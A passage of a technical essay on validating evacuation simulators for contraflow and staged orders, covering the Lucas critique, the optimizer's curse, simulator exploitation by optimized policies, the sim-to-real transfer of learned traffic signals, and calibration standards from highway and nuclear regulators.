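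Engineers planning hurricane contraflow used detailed models of the transitions into and out of the reversed lanes to find bottlenecks. Matching a simulator to a past evacuation without contraflow could not have revealed them. *Modeling and analysis of evacuation contraflow termini* concludes that the start and end points effectively determine the capacity of the reversed stretch. Lim and Wolshon (2005), in *Modeling and performance assessment of contraflow evacuation termination points*, found that keeping all lanes through the end point works better than merging them. The Louisiana Transportation Research Center found that the entry point can be just as limiting, and that the New Orleans design would probably create a bottleneck there. In North Carolina, NCDOT's *I-40 Lane Reversal Traffic Analysis* identified a bottleneck where the reversal began, and planners changed the layout so that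 traffic could fill all four lanes.

The capacity of the reversed lane is also uncertain. If it adds less than 1,000 vehicles an hour, plan C does worse than plan S even without the merge. About 870 vehicles used the reversed lanes at Fort McMurray in the busiest hour, though that count may reflect demand rather than capacity. Wolshon (2008) found that most roads in the Katrina evacuation carried flows well below the maximum in the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, despite very high demand. A simulator that doubles a road's capacity under contraflow therefore probably overestimates it.

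A full evacuation can also expose bottlenecks that a partial one would not, such as those that caused queues miles beyond Paradise. NIST (2023) calculated that evacuating only the three zones along Pentz Road would leave each outbound lane serving 316 occupied homes. When all of Paradise, Magalia and the nearby valleys evacuated, each lane served over 2,500 where their traffic joined the highways to the south. A simulator could match a small zoned evacuation perfectly and still model those highway junctions incorrectly.

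### People respond to the policy

The third statement also has a good defense. If a simulator contains the real causes, a new policy is just a new input, and the same rules turn it into a new outcome. This holds for merging traffic but not for a departure curve fitted to one evacuation, because the curve reflects how people responded to the policy in force at the time.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, economists fitted models to past data and then ran them with different government policies. Such a model has the form

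yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, θ (theta) is a set of fitted parameters that describe how people behave, and ε is random. To simulate another policy, the economist changed x and left θ alone. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that people choose their behavior partly on the basis of what they expect the policy to be, so θ changes when the policy does.

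One of Lucas's examples was inflation. In past data, businesses produced more when prices rose quickly. Lucas explained this by supposing that a seller whose price goes up can't tell whether demand for their own goods has risen or all prices have, and so produces a little more. A government that treated this relationship as fixed might raise inflation permanently to increase output, but sellers would come to expect the higher inflation and the extra output would disappear. The model might have forecast the economy well until the policy changed, so Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate policies. Economists still dispute how large the effect is in practice.

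In an evacuation simulator, θ includes the share of people who obey an order and the time they take to leave. Suppose the one-exit version of the invented town orders people out four hours before the fire closes the road. Everyone obeys because they can see the smoke, and 6,000 vehicles escape. A new policy issues the order two hours earlier, which gives all 9,000 vehicles enough time to leave. But the earlier forecast is less certain, so the policy also orders evacuations for fires that never arrive. After several of these, only 70 percent of households leave when ordered and the rest are still at home when the road closes, so 6,300 vehicles escape. A simulator that assumes everyone obeys would predict a gain of 3,000 vehicles, but the real gain is 300. If fewer than two-thirds obeyed, fewer vehicles would escape than under the late order.

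The same problem can arise in the traffic layer. The WiSE 2.0 dashboard lets a user change when people depart and immediately see the new probability of safe evacuation. It calculates this from a table of trip times by departure time in the original run, without rerunning the traffic. In the one-exit town, a driver who leaves *t* hours after the order waits *t* hours. If a user moved all the departures into the first hour, such a table would give an average wait of half an hour, but the actual average would be two and a half hours, because the wait depends on how many other people leave at the same time. The platform reruns the simulation when a user closes a road or changes the warning time, so this problem affects only the live view.

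### How people respond to staged and early orders

Most studies that predict the benefits of staged evacuation assume that everyone leaves when told to, according to *Modeling Evacuees’ Intended Responses to a Phased Hurricane Evacuation Order* (2023). That study drew on a survey of 415 households near Hampton Roads, Virginia. People who said they would evacuate from a Category 4 hurricane were asked what they would do if officials told their zone to wait for a later slot.

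| Intended response | Share of evacuees |
|---|---|
| Leave at the recommended time | 58 percent |
| Leave later than recommended | 1 percent |
| Ignore the recommended times | 22 percent |
| Leave with the first group | 8 percent |
| Don't know | 11 percent |

About two-thirds of the people who gave a definite answer said they would comply. They were stating their intentions for a storm that gives days of notice, and 19 percent of the households answered the survey. Fewer people would probably wait their turn if they could see flames.

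In one of the two groups that the study identified, people who expected longer delays on the road were also more likely to comply with an order to wait. If staged orders kept the roads clear, these people might expect shorter delays next time and be less willing to wait. Nobody has tested this, but it is the kind of feedback Lucas described.

In *Estimating Wildfire Evacuation Decision and Departure Timing Using Large-Scale GPS Data* (2021), Zhao, Xu and colleagues used phone data from the 2019 Kincade Fire to estimate that about 46 percent of people in the warning and order zones evacuated. More than half of all evacuees left before any official warning or order, or lived outside the zones. A simulator in which people leave only after an order would therefore exaggerate the effect of issuing orders earlier.

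Some of the apparent effect of early orders in the Palisades and Eaton fires may also come from residents seeing the fire, because officials tend to evacuate the closest areas first. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* reports a correlation of −0.48 between compliance and distance from the fire.

Under Lucas's argument, a modeler can still estimate how θ depends on the policy, provided that the policy is a settled rule that people understand. Paradise tried to create such a rule. Malay Mail (2018) reported that all 27,000 residents had tried to flee at once in 2008, and that officials staggered the 2018 orders to avoid a repeat. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab (2019), the town had taught residents their zones and the order in which they would leave. A departure curve fitted to the 2008 evacuation would not have included the effect of that teaching. Predicting people's response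 is harder still if an algorithm issues orders in a pattern that residents can't anticipate.

### Testing a counterfactual

The most direct test uses two evacuations with different policies. The modeler fits the simulator to the first, switches the policy and recorded facts such as the fire's path to those of the second, and predicts the second's outcome before looking at it.

A simulator used to evaluate an untried policy needs to predict how much the policy would change the outcome. Suppose that contraflow cut a town's real clearance time from 6 hours to 4.5. One simulator predicts 6 hours without contraflow and 3 with it, while another predicts 7 and 5.5. The first has a perfect hindcast of the evacuation without contraflow but doubles the benefit of using it. The second is an hour too slow in both cases but predicts the benefit correctly, so it is the better guide to whether contraflow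 is worth using.

Louisiana allows a before-and-after comparison in one place. It first used contraflow for a hurricane evacuation in Ivan in 2004, according to LSU (2025), and used it again for Katrina less than a year later. The population and roads can't have changed much in that time, but the storms differed and people had learned from experience. In Roads & Bridges' *Contra Productive*, an official says the state learned how to run contraflow during Ivan and that Katrina "helped us perfect it". A model fitted to Ivan might therefore underestimate the flow in Katrina even if it represented the roads correctly.

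A single fire can also provide a comparison. A modeler could fit a simulator to eastern Altadena and use it to predict departures in the west, where the evacuation order came hours later. At Fort McMurray, the modeler could fit the simulator to traffic from before drivers started using the reversed lanes and predict the traffic afterward. The fire was moving in both cases, so the simulator would need the fire's actual position as an input.

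Officials can choose the policy in a drill. They could even randomly assign half the households to leave at once and half to wait, which would be unacceptable in a real fire. The 2024 Roxborough Park drill tested a simpler instruction, to leave by the northern routes while two of the four emergency exits were closed. Dugstad and colleagues report that 78 participants said they followed the instructions, 22 said they took the shortest route and 12 said they took a familiar one, with some giving more than one reason. A few residents in the north drove south first.

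The uncertainty in the drill's measurements was larger than many policy effects. The figure of 28 minutes for 90 percent to leave counts only the vehicles that observers timed both leaving and arriving. It rises to 58 minutes when every recorded departure is included. Only about 12 percent of households took part. The drill also raised their average rating of their own preparedness from 2.8 to 3.7 out of 5, so a town that has held a drill may respond to the next order differently from one that hasn't.

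Component experiments measure one part of the system by itself. In the two-road town, someone could count the cars that pass through the merge in 15 minutes on a busy day. A merge that passes 2,000 vehicles an hour would let 500 through in that time, and plan C needs more than 625. Evacuations have reduced freeway capacity by up to 14 percent, so a cautious planner would want a count of about 730. The count is useful only if the lanes are laid out as they would be under contraflow and enough cars arrive to keep the merge full, for example after a football game.

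### When a ranking survives

Planners who only need to know which plan is better may not need an accurate clearance time, because errors that affect both plans equally don't change which one is faster. If every road in the two-road town, including the reversed lane, carries 20 percent less traffic than the simulator assumes, plan C takes 3.75 hours and plan S takes 4.5. Both plans take longer than predicted, but C is still faster.

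Let e be a plan's error, the simulated clearance time minus the real one, and let G be the simulated lead of plan C over plan S. The real lead is G − (e_S − e_C), so the simulated ranking is correct as long as e_S − e_C is less than G. In the example, G is 0.6 hours. The merge causes an error of −1.5 hours for plan C and none for plan S, so e_S − e_C is 1.5 hours and the real ranking is reversed.

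A simulator's errors are likely to be similar for two plans that use the same roads in the same way, but a plan that uses them in a new way may introduce an error that the other doesn't share. A simulated comparison of an evacuation order at noon with one at 1 p.m. is therefore more reliable than a comparison of contraflow with ordinary traffic.

A ranking of policies can also hold for every possible value of an unknown quantity, such as compliance. In the one-exit town, the last car from the zone nearest the fire gets out in 6 hours under a general order. Under staged orders, it gets out in 2 hours if everyone waits their turn and in 6 hours if nobody does. Staging is therefore never worse on this measure, however many people wait, provided the nearest zone still leaves when told.

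Planners can look for options with the same property. In the two-road town, they could reverse road A and open road B to evacuees. If the merge passes 2,000 vehicles an hour, this plan clears the town in 3 hours. At 1,500, the lowest capacity consistent with the record, it takes 3.6 hours, the same as plan S. Planners can therefore prefer this plan to S on clearance time without knowing the merge's exact capacity, but it leaves no road for fire engines.

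Rankings also depend on the measure, as Zhao and Wong found in Berkeley. Some decisions need the numbers as well as the ranking. If the fire will close both roads out of the two-road town in two hours, plan S gets 5,000 vehicles out, while plan C gets out between 4,000 and 6,000, depending on whether the merge limits it. Either plan leaves thousands of people in town, and officials need to know roughly how many to decide which neighborhoods to send to a refuge site instead.

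## Model exploitation: how optimization seeks out simulator errors

An optimizer tries thousands of policies in a simulator, most of which nobody has ever used, and keeps the one with the best score. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Model exploitation happens when the optimizer finds policies that score well only because the simulator is wrong. It can do this without detecting the error, as long as it tries enough policies to come across one that benefits from it.

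### Policies built so far

Most published evacuation policies are fixed plans that people drew up or an optimizer computed. Reinforcement learning is rare and has mostly been used for routing.

| Measure | Place | How the policy was found | Score | Gain in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes for each car | Lytton | Reinforcement learning | Points for reaching an exit, penalties for fire, steps and busy roads | Busiest road carries 10 of 42 cars instead of 38 |
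| Share of drivers taking each road | Lahaina | Numerical optimization | Cars on the roads over time, weighted by distance to the exit | 12 to 14 more cars out, or none |
| Zone order | Berkeley | By hand | Vehicles the fire front reaches | Over 90 percent fewer |
| Lane reversal | Paradise | By hand | Average time to reach an exit | 0.25 hours instead of 0.73 |
| Lane reversal | Mill Valley | By hand | Average time to reach an exit | 0.26 hours instead of 1.05 |
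| Lane reversal | Lahaina | By hand | Cars out of town | 140 or 685 more |

Nobody has measured any of these gains in an actual evacuation. The closest thing to a check is Chen and colleagues' comparison of simulated jams with abandoned cars in Paradise. For Mill Valley, a California city in a narrow valley, they had no real evacuation to compare with. They also tuned both contraflow plans by watching the simulated traffic and changing junctions that jammed, so they designed and evaluated each plan in the same simulator.

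The Lahaina results show how much a claimed gain can depend on a few inputs. Annie Lu, Andrea Bertozzi and colleagues first optimized the share of drivers who take each road at every junction. With light traffic, this raised the number of cars that escaped over nearly four and a half hours by 12 to 14, from about 3,780. With heavier traffic, the optimizer's score changed by up to 2 percent but the number of cars that escaped stayed at 8,834, so a policy can improve its score without getting more cars out.

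Reversing a lane on the northern exit did more. In the congested case, 685 more cars got out between 3:25 and 4:47 p.m. The roads feeding the exit could supply 2,500 cars an hour, and each exit lane could carry 1,000. A third lane therefore raised the flow from 2,000 to 2,500, and 500 extra cars an hour for 82 minutes comes to 683. The simulated gain therefore follows almost entirely from the assumed capacities. The estimate is still fairly safe, provided nothing farther along the road holds up traffic, because the reversed lane has to carry only 500 cars an hour, half its assumed capacity.

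Other optimizers make stronger assumptions. *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (Borgwardt, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) computes the routes that get the most people to safety before a deadline, then recomputes them as new fire data arrive. The paper tests the method on three places with historic deadly fires, mainly to show that it runs fast enough to use during an evacuation. Vehicles in its network can wait only where they start or finish, so everyone stays at home until there is room and no queue forms on a road. The resulting plan is an upper limit on what perfectly timed departures could achieve.

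*Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (2020) adds contraflow by giving each road the combined capacity of both its directions. The optimizer then reverses a road wherever the planned flow exceeds its normal capacity. If reversed lanes carry less traffic than ordinary ones, which is likely, the plan overestimates capacity only on the roads the optimizer reverses.

Few papers train evacuation policies for tasks other than routing. *GREAT-EER* plans routes for evacuation buses, and uses reinforcement learning because there are no good existing solutions to imitate. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) trains a policy that reassigns lanes as traffic changes, but notes that evacuation studies have mostly used a fixed set of reversed roads. *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025) simulates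 self-driving cars that respond to congestion using SUMO's built-in rerouting, not a trained policy. Trained policies for staging zones or timing signals in a wildfire are even harder to find, although learned signal control for everyday traffic is a large field.

Research on aerial firefighting and building evacuation is at a similar stage. Çakır and colleagues trained a simulated air tanker to put out fires on a 20-by-20 grid, varying where the fire and the aircraft started but keeping the wind fixed. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026) describes a model that identifies safe routes through a single-story floor plan, with a multilevel version in development.

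### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner tests 20 plans that all truly take 5.0 hours, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. The smallest of the 20 predictions is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the true time, so the best-looking plan appears to take about 4.1 hours (5.0 − 1.87 × 0.5). With 1,000 plans, the smallest prediction averages 3.24 standard deviations below the true time, and the best-looking plan appears to take about 3.4 hours. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

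The size of the effect depends on whether the errors are independent across plans. If the simulator's exit capacity is too high, every plan looks too fast by a similar amount, so the same plan still looks best. The last column of the table assumes that 90 percent of the error variance is common to all plans.

| Plans tried | Best plan appears to take, independent errors | Best plan appears to take, mostly shared errors |
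|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 20 | 4.1 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 100 | 3.7 hours | 4.5 to 4.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours |

Shared errors shrink the curse but don't make the simulator more accurate. Any one prediction is still typically off by half an hour.

Errors can also be shared within a group of plans. Suppose the 1,000 plans consist of 20 designs with 50 variants each, and all the variants of a design have the same error. The best plan then appears to take 4.1 hours, as it would with 20 plans. But so do the other 49 variants of its design, and a planner could easily mistake that agreement for strong evidence. This pattern is realistic for contraflow, since every plan that reverses a certain road depends on the same guess about that road's capacity.

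Optimization can still help because real plans differ. Suppose the true clearance times of 1,000 plans are spread around 5.0 hours with a standard deviation of 0.5 hours, and the simulator's error has the same standard deviation. The plan with the shortest predicted time then appears to take 2.7 hours but actually takes about 3.9, which is still more than an hour faster than a typical plan. If the true times have a standard deviation of only 0.1 hours, the selected plan appears to take 3.3 hours but actually takes 4.9, so the predicted saving is an hour and 40 minutes and the actual saving is about four minutes.

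A planner who knew both spreads could correct for this by discounting the apparent gain by half in the first case and by 96 percent in the second. But it is hard to know how large the simulator's error is for untried plans.

Averaging several simulator runs for each plan reduces error from random draws, such as which driver leaves when, but not errors that are the same in every run, such as a missing stop sign. GREAT-EER generates a set of routes and returns the one with the best result. If the travel times in those runs are random, the chosen route's score is partly due to luck, and a second set of runs would give a fairer score.

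### How small errors add up

The optimizer's curse treats each plan's error as a single number. In a simulation, that error accumulates from one time step to the next, and a result called the simulation lemma limits how large it can become. Versions of the lemma differ in their constants, so the convention matters. Here, a policy runs for H steps and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The simulator and reality start in the same state and use the same reward. The error per step, ε (epsilon), is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event at the next step, taken over every state and every action. Then, for any policy,

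|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε H(H − 1)/2

where V is the expected total reward.

At each step, the simulated evacuation and the real one diverge with probability at most ε. The probability that they have diverged after t steps is therefore at most tε, and once they have, their rewards for a step can differ by at most 1. Summing 0, ε, 2ε, …, (H − 1)ε gives the bound.

A six-hour evacuation simulated in one-minute steps has H = 360. With an error of 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.001 × 360 × 359 / 2, or about 65 out of a possible 360. If the reward each minute is the share of the town's vehicles that have escaped, the total reward is 360 minus the average escape time in minutes. The simulated average escape time could therefore be wrong by more than an hour, even though the error per step is only 0.001.

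With an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 646. The total reward can't exceed 360, so the bound rules nothing out. A tighter version, which uses the fact that two runs can diverge only once, gives 263 but is hardly more useful.

Optimizing in the simulator doubles the error bound. The policy that is best in reality may score up to 65 too low in the simulator, and the policy that scores highest there may score up to 65 too high. The chosen policy could therefore be as much as 129 worse in reality than the best one available.

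The lemma describes the worst case, and most simulations do much better. For example, if one car sets off a minute late, the difference disappears when the queue clears. But ε has to cover every state that a policy might reach, while calibration data cover only the states that occurred in past evacuations. A simulator in which fire never closes the exit road may be nearly perfect on an ordinary day. But if the real chance of closure is 1 in 100 per minute when the fire is close, the simulator's error in those minutes is at least 0.01, which is enough by itself to make the bound useless.

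The lemma also requires a fairly coarse state. No simulator predicts the exact position of 9,000 cars a minute ahead, so at that level of detail ε is close to 1. A small ε is plausible only for summaries, such as the length of each queue, and only if those summaries contain everything that affects what happens next.

### What an exploit looks like

Teleporting in SUMO is a clear example. SUMO removes a car that has been stuck for five minutes and puts it back farther along its route. Suppose 5,625 vehicles in the invented town with one exit start at the top of the main street, and the other 3,375 start on 75 side streets, 45 on each. The main street carries 1,500 vehicles an hour to the exit, and its traffic has priority.

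A sensible policy orders the side streets out in turn, and the last car leaves after 6 hours. Another policy orders everyone out at once. The main street fills up, and the first car on each side street can't get in. SUMO teleports that car after five minutes. Since the main street is full all the way to the exit, the car reappears on the open road beyond the exit. The 75 side streets each release 12 cars an hour this way, or 900 in total. Another 1,500 an hour use the exit, so 2,400 cars an hour leave the simulated town, and it empties in 3 hours 45 minutes.

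On a real road, the cars on the side streets would wait until the main street cleared at 3 hours 45 minutes, and the last of them would leave after 6 hours. An algorithm that minimizes simulated clearance time would learn to cause traffic jams in the town.

Counting teleports would catch this policy, because more than a third of all cars teleport. A policy with a smaller exploit, such as locking up a single block, would be harder to spot because it loses only a few minutes in the simulator and stays well below any usual limit on teleports.

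Simulators that never close roads for fire have a subtler problem, because nothing in their output looks wrong. Suppose a town's second exit is a wooded canyon road that carries 500 vehicles an hour, and sending a quarter of the traffic there cuts clearance time from 6 hours to 4.5. This is the better choice in every simulated fire, so the trained policy always does it. If a real fire reached the canyon after two hours, 500 cars would be standing in a queue two and a half miles long. A penalty for driving into fire doesn't help unless the simulated fire can reach the road.

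A policy can exploit the simulator's handling of crashes in the same way. Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for learned traffic signals, that SUMO's traffic is collision-free by design and that would-be crashes become emergency stops. A policy that forces cars through a merge with very small gaps therefore loses only a few seconds in simulation, whereas a real crash could close the road for an hour or more.

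Rafi and colleagues also found an exploit in their own benchmark, though it was in the score rather than the traffic model. They rewarded signal policies for fairness, measured by how evenly a junction served its incoming roads. In gridlock, almost no cars get through from any direction, so service is almost perfectly even, and a policy that locked up the junction scored better than one that was actually fair. They fixed this by also penalizing waiting time. A score that rewards evacuating the same share of each neighborhood's residents at any given time could have the same problem, because a policy under which nobody leaves would score perfectly.

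### Learned traffic signals outside their simulator

The best measurements of how learned policies perform outside their training simulator come from research on traffic signal control. *Prompt to Transfer* (2023) moved learned signal policies directly into four altered settings that stood in for the real world and found a large drop in performance. Sim2Signal tests this much more widely, on ten road networks from five cities in the United States, Germany and China. Rafi and colleagues trained policies in the CityFlow simulator and then ran them in SUMO, which represented the real world.

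They first calibrated the two simulators until a trained policy gave nearly the same travel times in both, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they changed one thing at a time in SUMO. The table gives average travel times in seconds for policies trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The fixed-time plan gives each direction 30 seconds of green in turn, regardless of traffic.

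| Network | Learned policy, in training | Learned policy, in SUMO | With noisy sensors | With a 20-second delay | Fixed-time plan, in SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 junction | 143 | 151 | 163 | 516 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 118 | 127 | 1,107 | 2,171 | 183 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 42 | 55 | 56 | 188 | 114 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 355 | 359 | 511 | 1,070 | 559 |

Without modifications, the learned policy beat the fixed-time plan on all ten networks. When each signal change took effect 20 seconds after the policy chose it, the policy's travel times on every network were at least triple those in training and worse than the fixed-time plan's. The delay doesn't affect the fixed-time plan, which follows a preset schedule.

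Sensor noise had much less consistent effects. It made almost no difference in Cologne but increased travel time ninefold in Bullhead City, where only 419 vehicles got through in an hour instead of more than 1,300. With the same noise there, travel time was 130 seconds under MaxPressure, a simple rule that gives green to the direction where the upstream queue most exceeds the downstream one. No one could have predicted the difference between the two cities from the policies' training scores, which were good in both.

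The results for delay matter most for evacuation, where orders take far longer than signals to have an effect. The signal policies made a decision every 10 seconds, so a 20-second delay puts them two decisions behind. In Paradise, the first automated calls for some zones went out 31 minutes after the incident commander's request. With that delay, an evacuation policy that reviewed its orders every 15 minutes would also be about two decisions behind, and residents would still need time to pack.

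Rafi and colleagues also made SUMO's drivers slower and more cautious. In their setting for heavily loaded vehicles, the time gap between cars rises from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and the gap between stationary cars from 0.5 to 2.5 meters. Under SUMO's car-following rule, these changes cut an open lane's capacity by about a third, well beyond the losses of 2 to 14 percent that detectors recorded in wildfire evacuations. The slower, more cautious driving typically harmed the policies less than delay did.

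Measurements from actual streets are scarcer. According to Rafi and colleagues, developers design each real-world system for a single site and test it as a whole, which makes it hard to tell how much each precaution helped. Their own benchmark changes only one thing at a time, and they leave lane closures and combinations of changes to future work. A wildfire would bring both, along with failed sensors. Sensors fail even without a fire. In a seven-month study that Rafi and colleagues cite, a quarter of 2,263 freeway detectors reported no data at all.

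### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training. The algorithm might face a different road capacity, departure curve and fire speed in every episode, so it can't rely on any one value being right. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, explain that this is done because policies trained in a single environment tend to memorize it. They cite evidence that good generalization may take thousands of variants, which is a lot of computation when one run of Paradise takes up to an hour.

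In Sim2Signal, randomization helped in some places and hurt in others. With noisy sensors in Bullhead City, it cut travel time from 1,107 seconds to 142. At a single junction in Ingolstadt, under milder noise, it raised travel time from 40 seconds to 108, and in the Hangzhou network from 479 to 775. With delayed signal changes, the best methods predicted what traffic would look like once a change took effect. One of them, Delayed-Q, cut travel time in Bullhead City from 2,171 seconds to 139. Training under the delay without predicting its effect helped much less. Rafi and colleagues conclude that estimating what has changed usually works better than making a policy insensitive to change.

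Randomization also requires the modeler to choose probabilities. In the invented town, a second exit cuts clearance time from 6 hours to 4.5 if drivers keep a crossing clear, but raises it to 7 if they block it. If the crossing is blocked in half of the simulated runs, clearance with the second exit averages 5.75 hours, so an algorithm that minimizes average clearance time uses it. If the crossing is blocked in more than 60 percent of runs, the algorithm avoids the exit. Nobody has measured how often drivers would block the crossing, so the policy depends on the modeler's guess.

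Worst-case optimization, also called robust optimization, chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no odds. Here it rejects the second exit, because 7 hours is worse than 6. This is cautious but gives up an hour and a half if drivers would have kept the crossing clear. The choice also depends on which cases the modeler includes. If one of them is a fire that closes every road after an hour, almost every plan that keeps the exits full does equally badly in the worst case, and the method cannot choose between them. Posting a police officer at the crossing would be better than either plan, because the town would clear in 4.5 hours, but neither method would find that option unless the modeler had included it.

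An ensemble averages the predictions of several simulators, or of one simulator with several plausible calibrations. If four simulators each have independent errors of 0.5 hours, their average has an error of 0.25 hours, and the best of 1,000 equal plans appears to take 4.2 hours instead of the 3.4 it appears to take with one simulator. An algorithm can also avoid policies for which the simulators' predictions differ widely. But the errors of evacuation simulators are rarely independent. If all four simulators take their roads from the same online map and stop at the edge of town, they will all predict that contraflow works, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. Randomization and worst-case optimization have the same weakness, because varying a simulator's parameters can't reveal a bottleneck that isn't in it.

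Simple policies give optimization fewer chances to find a simulator error. A rule such as "order the next zone out when the queue is shorter than a mile" has one number to tune, and a planner might try 20 values for it, while training a neural network searches a vastly larger set of policies. People can also read a simple rule and notice that it does something odd. Chen and colleagues wanted plans that need little supervision, no electricity and no new construction, which removes several ways to fail. However, simple policies perform worse when the simulator is right, as in the calibrated signal tests, where the fixed-time plan lost on every network. They are not always more robust to errors, either. MaxPressure performed well under noise in Bullhead City, but with a 20-second delay it did worse than the learned policy on six of the ten networks. Even a simple contraflow plan can depend entirely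 on a merge 15 kilometers away.

A second simulator can test a policy that an optimizer found in the first. The best of the 1,000 equal plans appeared to take 3.4 hours in the first simulator. If the two simulators' errors are independent, that plan will take 5.0 hours on average in the second, and the apparent gain will disappear. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will take 4.2 hours on average, and half of the false gain will remain. The test also becomes less reliable as it is used to compare more plans. If a planner runs 100 of the plans through the second simulator and picks the best, that plan will appear to take about 3.7 hours even with independent errors, because the planner is now selecting for the second simulator's errors too.

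Two simulators can agree on a learned policy's travel time but disagree on how much time it saves. In Sim2Signal, the learned policy's average travel time at a single junction in Hangzhou was 113.8 seconds in CityFlow and 114.1 in SUMO. Rafi and colleagues had calibrated the simulators to match on that policy but not on the fixed-time plan, which took about 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO. The learned policy therefore saved 438 seconds per trip in CityFlow and 163 in SUMO. A planner who tested only the new policy in both simulators would have missed this disagreement, so the second simulator needs to run the existing plan as well.

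## Validation standards and what a trained policy would need

A planner who has run a new plan and the existing one in two simulators still has to decide how closely the results must match. Highway agencies, nuclear regulators and fire engineers have faced the same question with their own models. Some have set numerical pass marks, but none of them had wildfire evacuations in mind.

### Pass marks for road traffic

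The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) rewrote its calibration rules in 2019, partly to remove criteria such as a match "to the analyst's satisfaction". The new rules, in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (Wunderlich, Vasudevan and Wang, 2019), cover microscopic models, which agencies mostly use to compare road improvements. The modeler sorts recorded days into groups with similar demand, weather and incidents, then fits the model to one representative day from each group. The modeler doesn't use an average of several days, because averaging a day with a crash and a day without one produces a jam that never happened.

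The model then has to pass four tests on each measure, such as the travel time along a route in every 15-minute interval:

- At least 95 percent of the simulated values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the representative day, where the standard deviation describes how much the days in the group differ.
- At least two-thirds lie within one standard deviation, including the values for the two most critical intervals.
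- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days.
- The average error, with overestimates and underestimates canceling out, is no more than a third of that difference.

In the worked example, which uses 12 mornings in a fictional city, the simulated travel times were off by 1.1 minutes on average, well within the limit of 1.84. But 15 of the 17 simulated times were too long, and the average overestimate of 1.0 minute exceeded the limit of 0.61, so the model failed the fourth test, which checks for bias. An evacuation model needs a test like this because a model that always underestimates travel times is more dangerous than one that errs equally in both directions.

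The limits themselves can't be applied to a wildfire evacuation. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) advises modelers in its *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* to form the groups from at least 100 days of data, but a town that has fled one fire has only one day of evacuation data. The standard deviation of a single day, calculated as in the worked example, is zero, so a simulator would have to match every recorded value exactly. The limit in the third test becomes zero divided by zero, because there are no other days to compare.

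Data from a second evacuation hardly helps. Suppose the invented town with one exit cleared in 6 hours in one fire and in 7.5 hours in another, when a crash blocked the exit. Any model of the first evacuation whose clearance time was off by up to an hour and a half would then pass the third test. A slower second evacuation would make the test even easier to pass. Wunderlich and colleagues would put the day with the crash in a different group, but that would leave only one evacuation in each group.

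The UK's Department for Transport still compares hourly counts, as FHWA did before 2019. Its *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) covers models of average traffic, often over a single hour, for judging road schemes. Its guideline is that GEH, a measure of the mismatch between modeled and counted flows, should be below 5 in more than 85 percent of cases. Simulated journey times should be within 15 percent of measured times, or within a minute if that is more, on over 85 percent of routes. Microscopic models should meet both the 15 percent and 60-second limits. In Texas, TxDOT's *Acceptability Criteria* set a stricter GEH limit of 3 for all state roads in the area studied, on projects that still use FHWA's older method.

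A town with 20 counted roads would need 18 to pass, and the other two could fail by any margin. In Paradise, those two could have been Pentz Road and Clark Road, half of the southern exits. The 60-second limit is too fine for the Paradise record, in which many times are uncertain by 15 minutes, so nobody could tell whether a simulator had met it.

Passing a validation test on traffic counts is also no evidence that a simulator can predict the effects of an untried policy. In the two-road town, two simulators could both score a perfect GEH of zero on the earlier evacuation, even if one predicted that contraflow would help and the other that it would hurt.

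The Department for Transport warns that a model can meet every guideline and still be unfit for its purpose, or miss some and still be usable. It asks whether "robust conclusions" can be drawn from the results, and recommends varying the weaker parts of a model to see whether the conclusion changes.

Two of its rules suit wildfire well. Under the first, any adjustment that brings a model closer to the data is calibration, so validation requires independent data. The second is to measure demand upstream of the back of the queue, not at the stop line. The counters at Fort McMurray did not meet the second rule because they were on a road that was already full.

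### Nuclear plants, buildings and spacecraft

The nuclear industry has the closest thing to a standard for evacuation simulators. After each ten-year census, US plants must submit a new estimate of how long it would take to evacuate the surrounding area (Jones, Parr and Smith, *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the method in *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, last revised in 2021. Each plant reports how long it would take for 90 percent and for 100 percent of people to leave an area that usually extends about 10 miles from the plant. Officials base their decisions on the 90 percent figure because the last few people take much longer to leave.

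No plant has to meet a particular evacuation time. The estimate is meant to help officials decide what to tell people, and the NRC stresses that overestimates are as unhelpful as underestimates. This also applies to wildfires, where an inflated estimate can lead officials to keep people at home when they still have time to leave.

The 90 percent figure is less suitable because it excludes the last vehicles to leave, which a fire is most likely to catch. In the invented town, 90 percent of the vehicles are out after 5 hours 24 minutes, but 900 are still inside.

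One of the NRC's numerical tests sets how many times to run a simulator that uses random draws:

N = (Zσ/E)²

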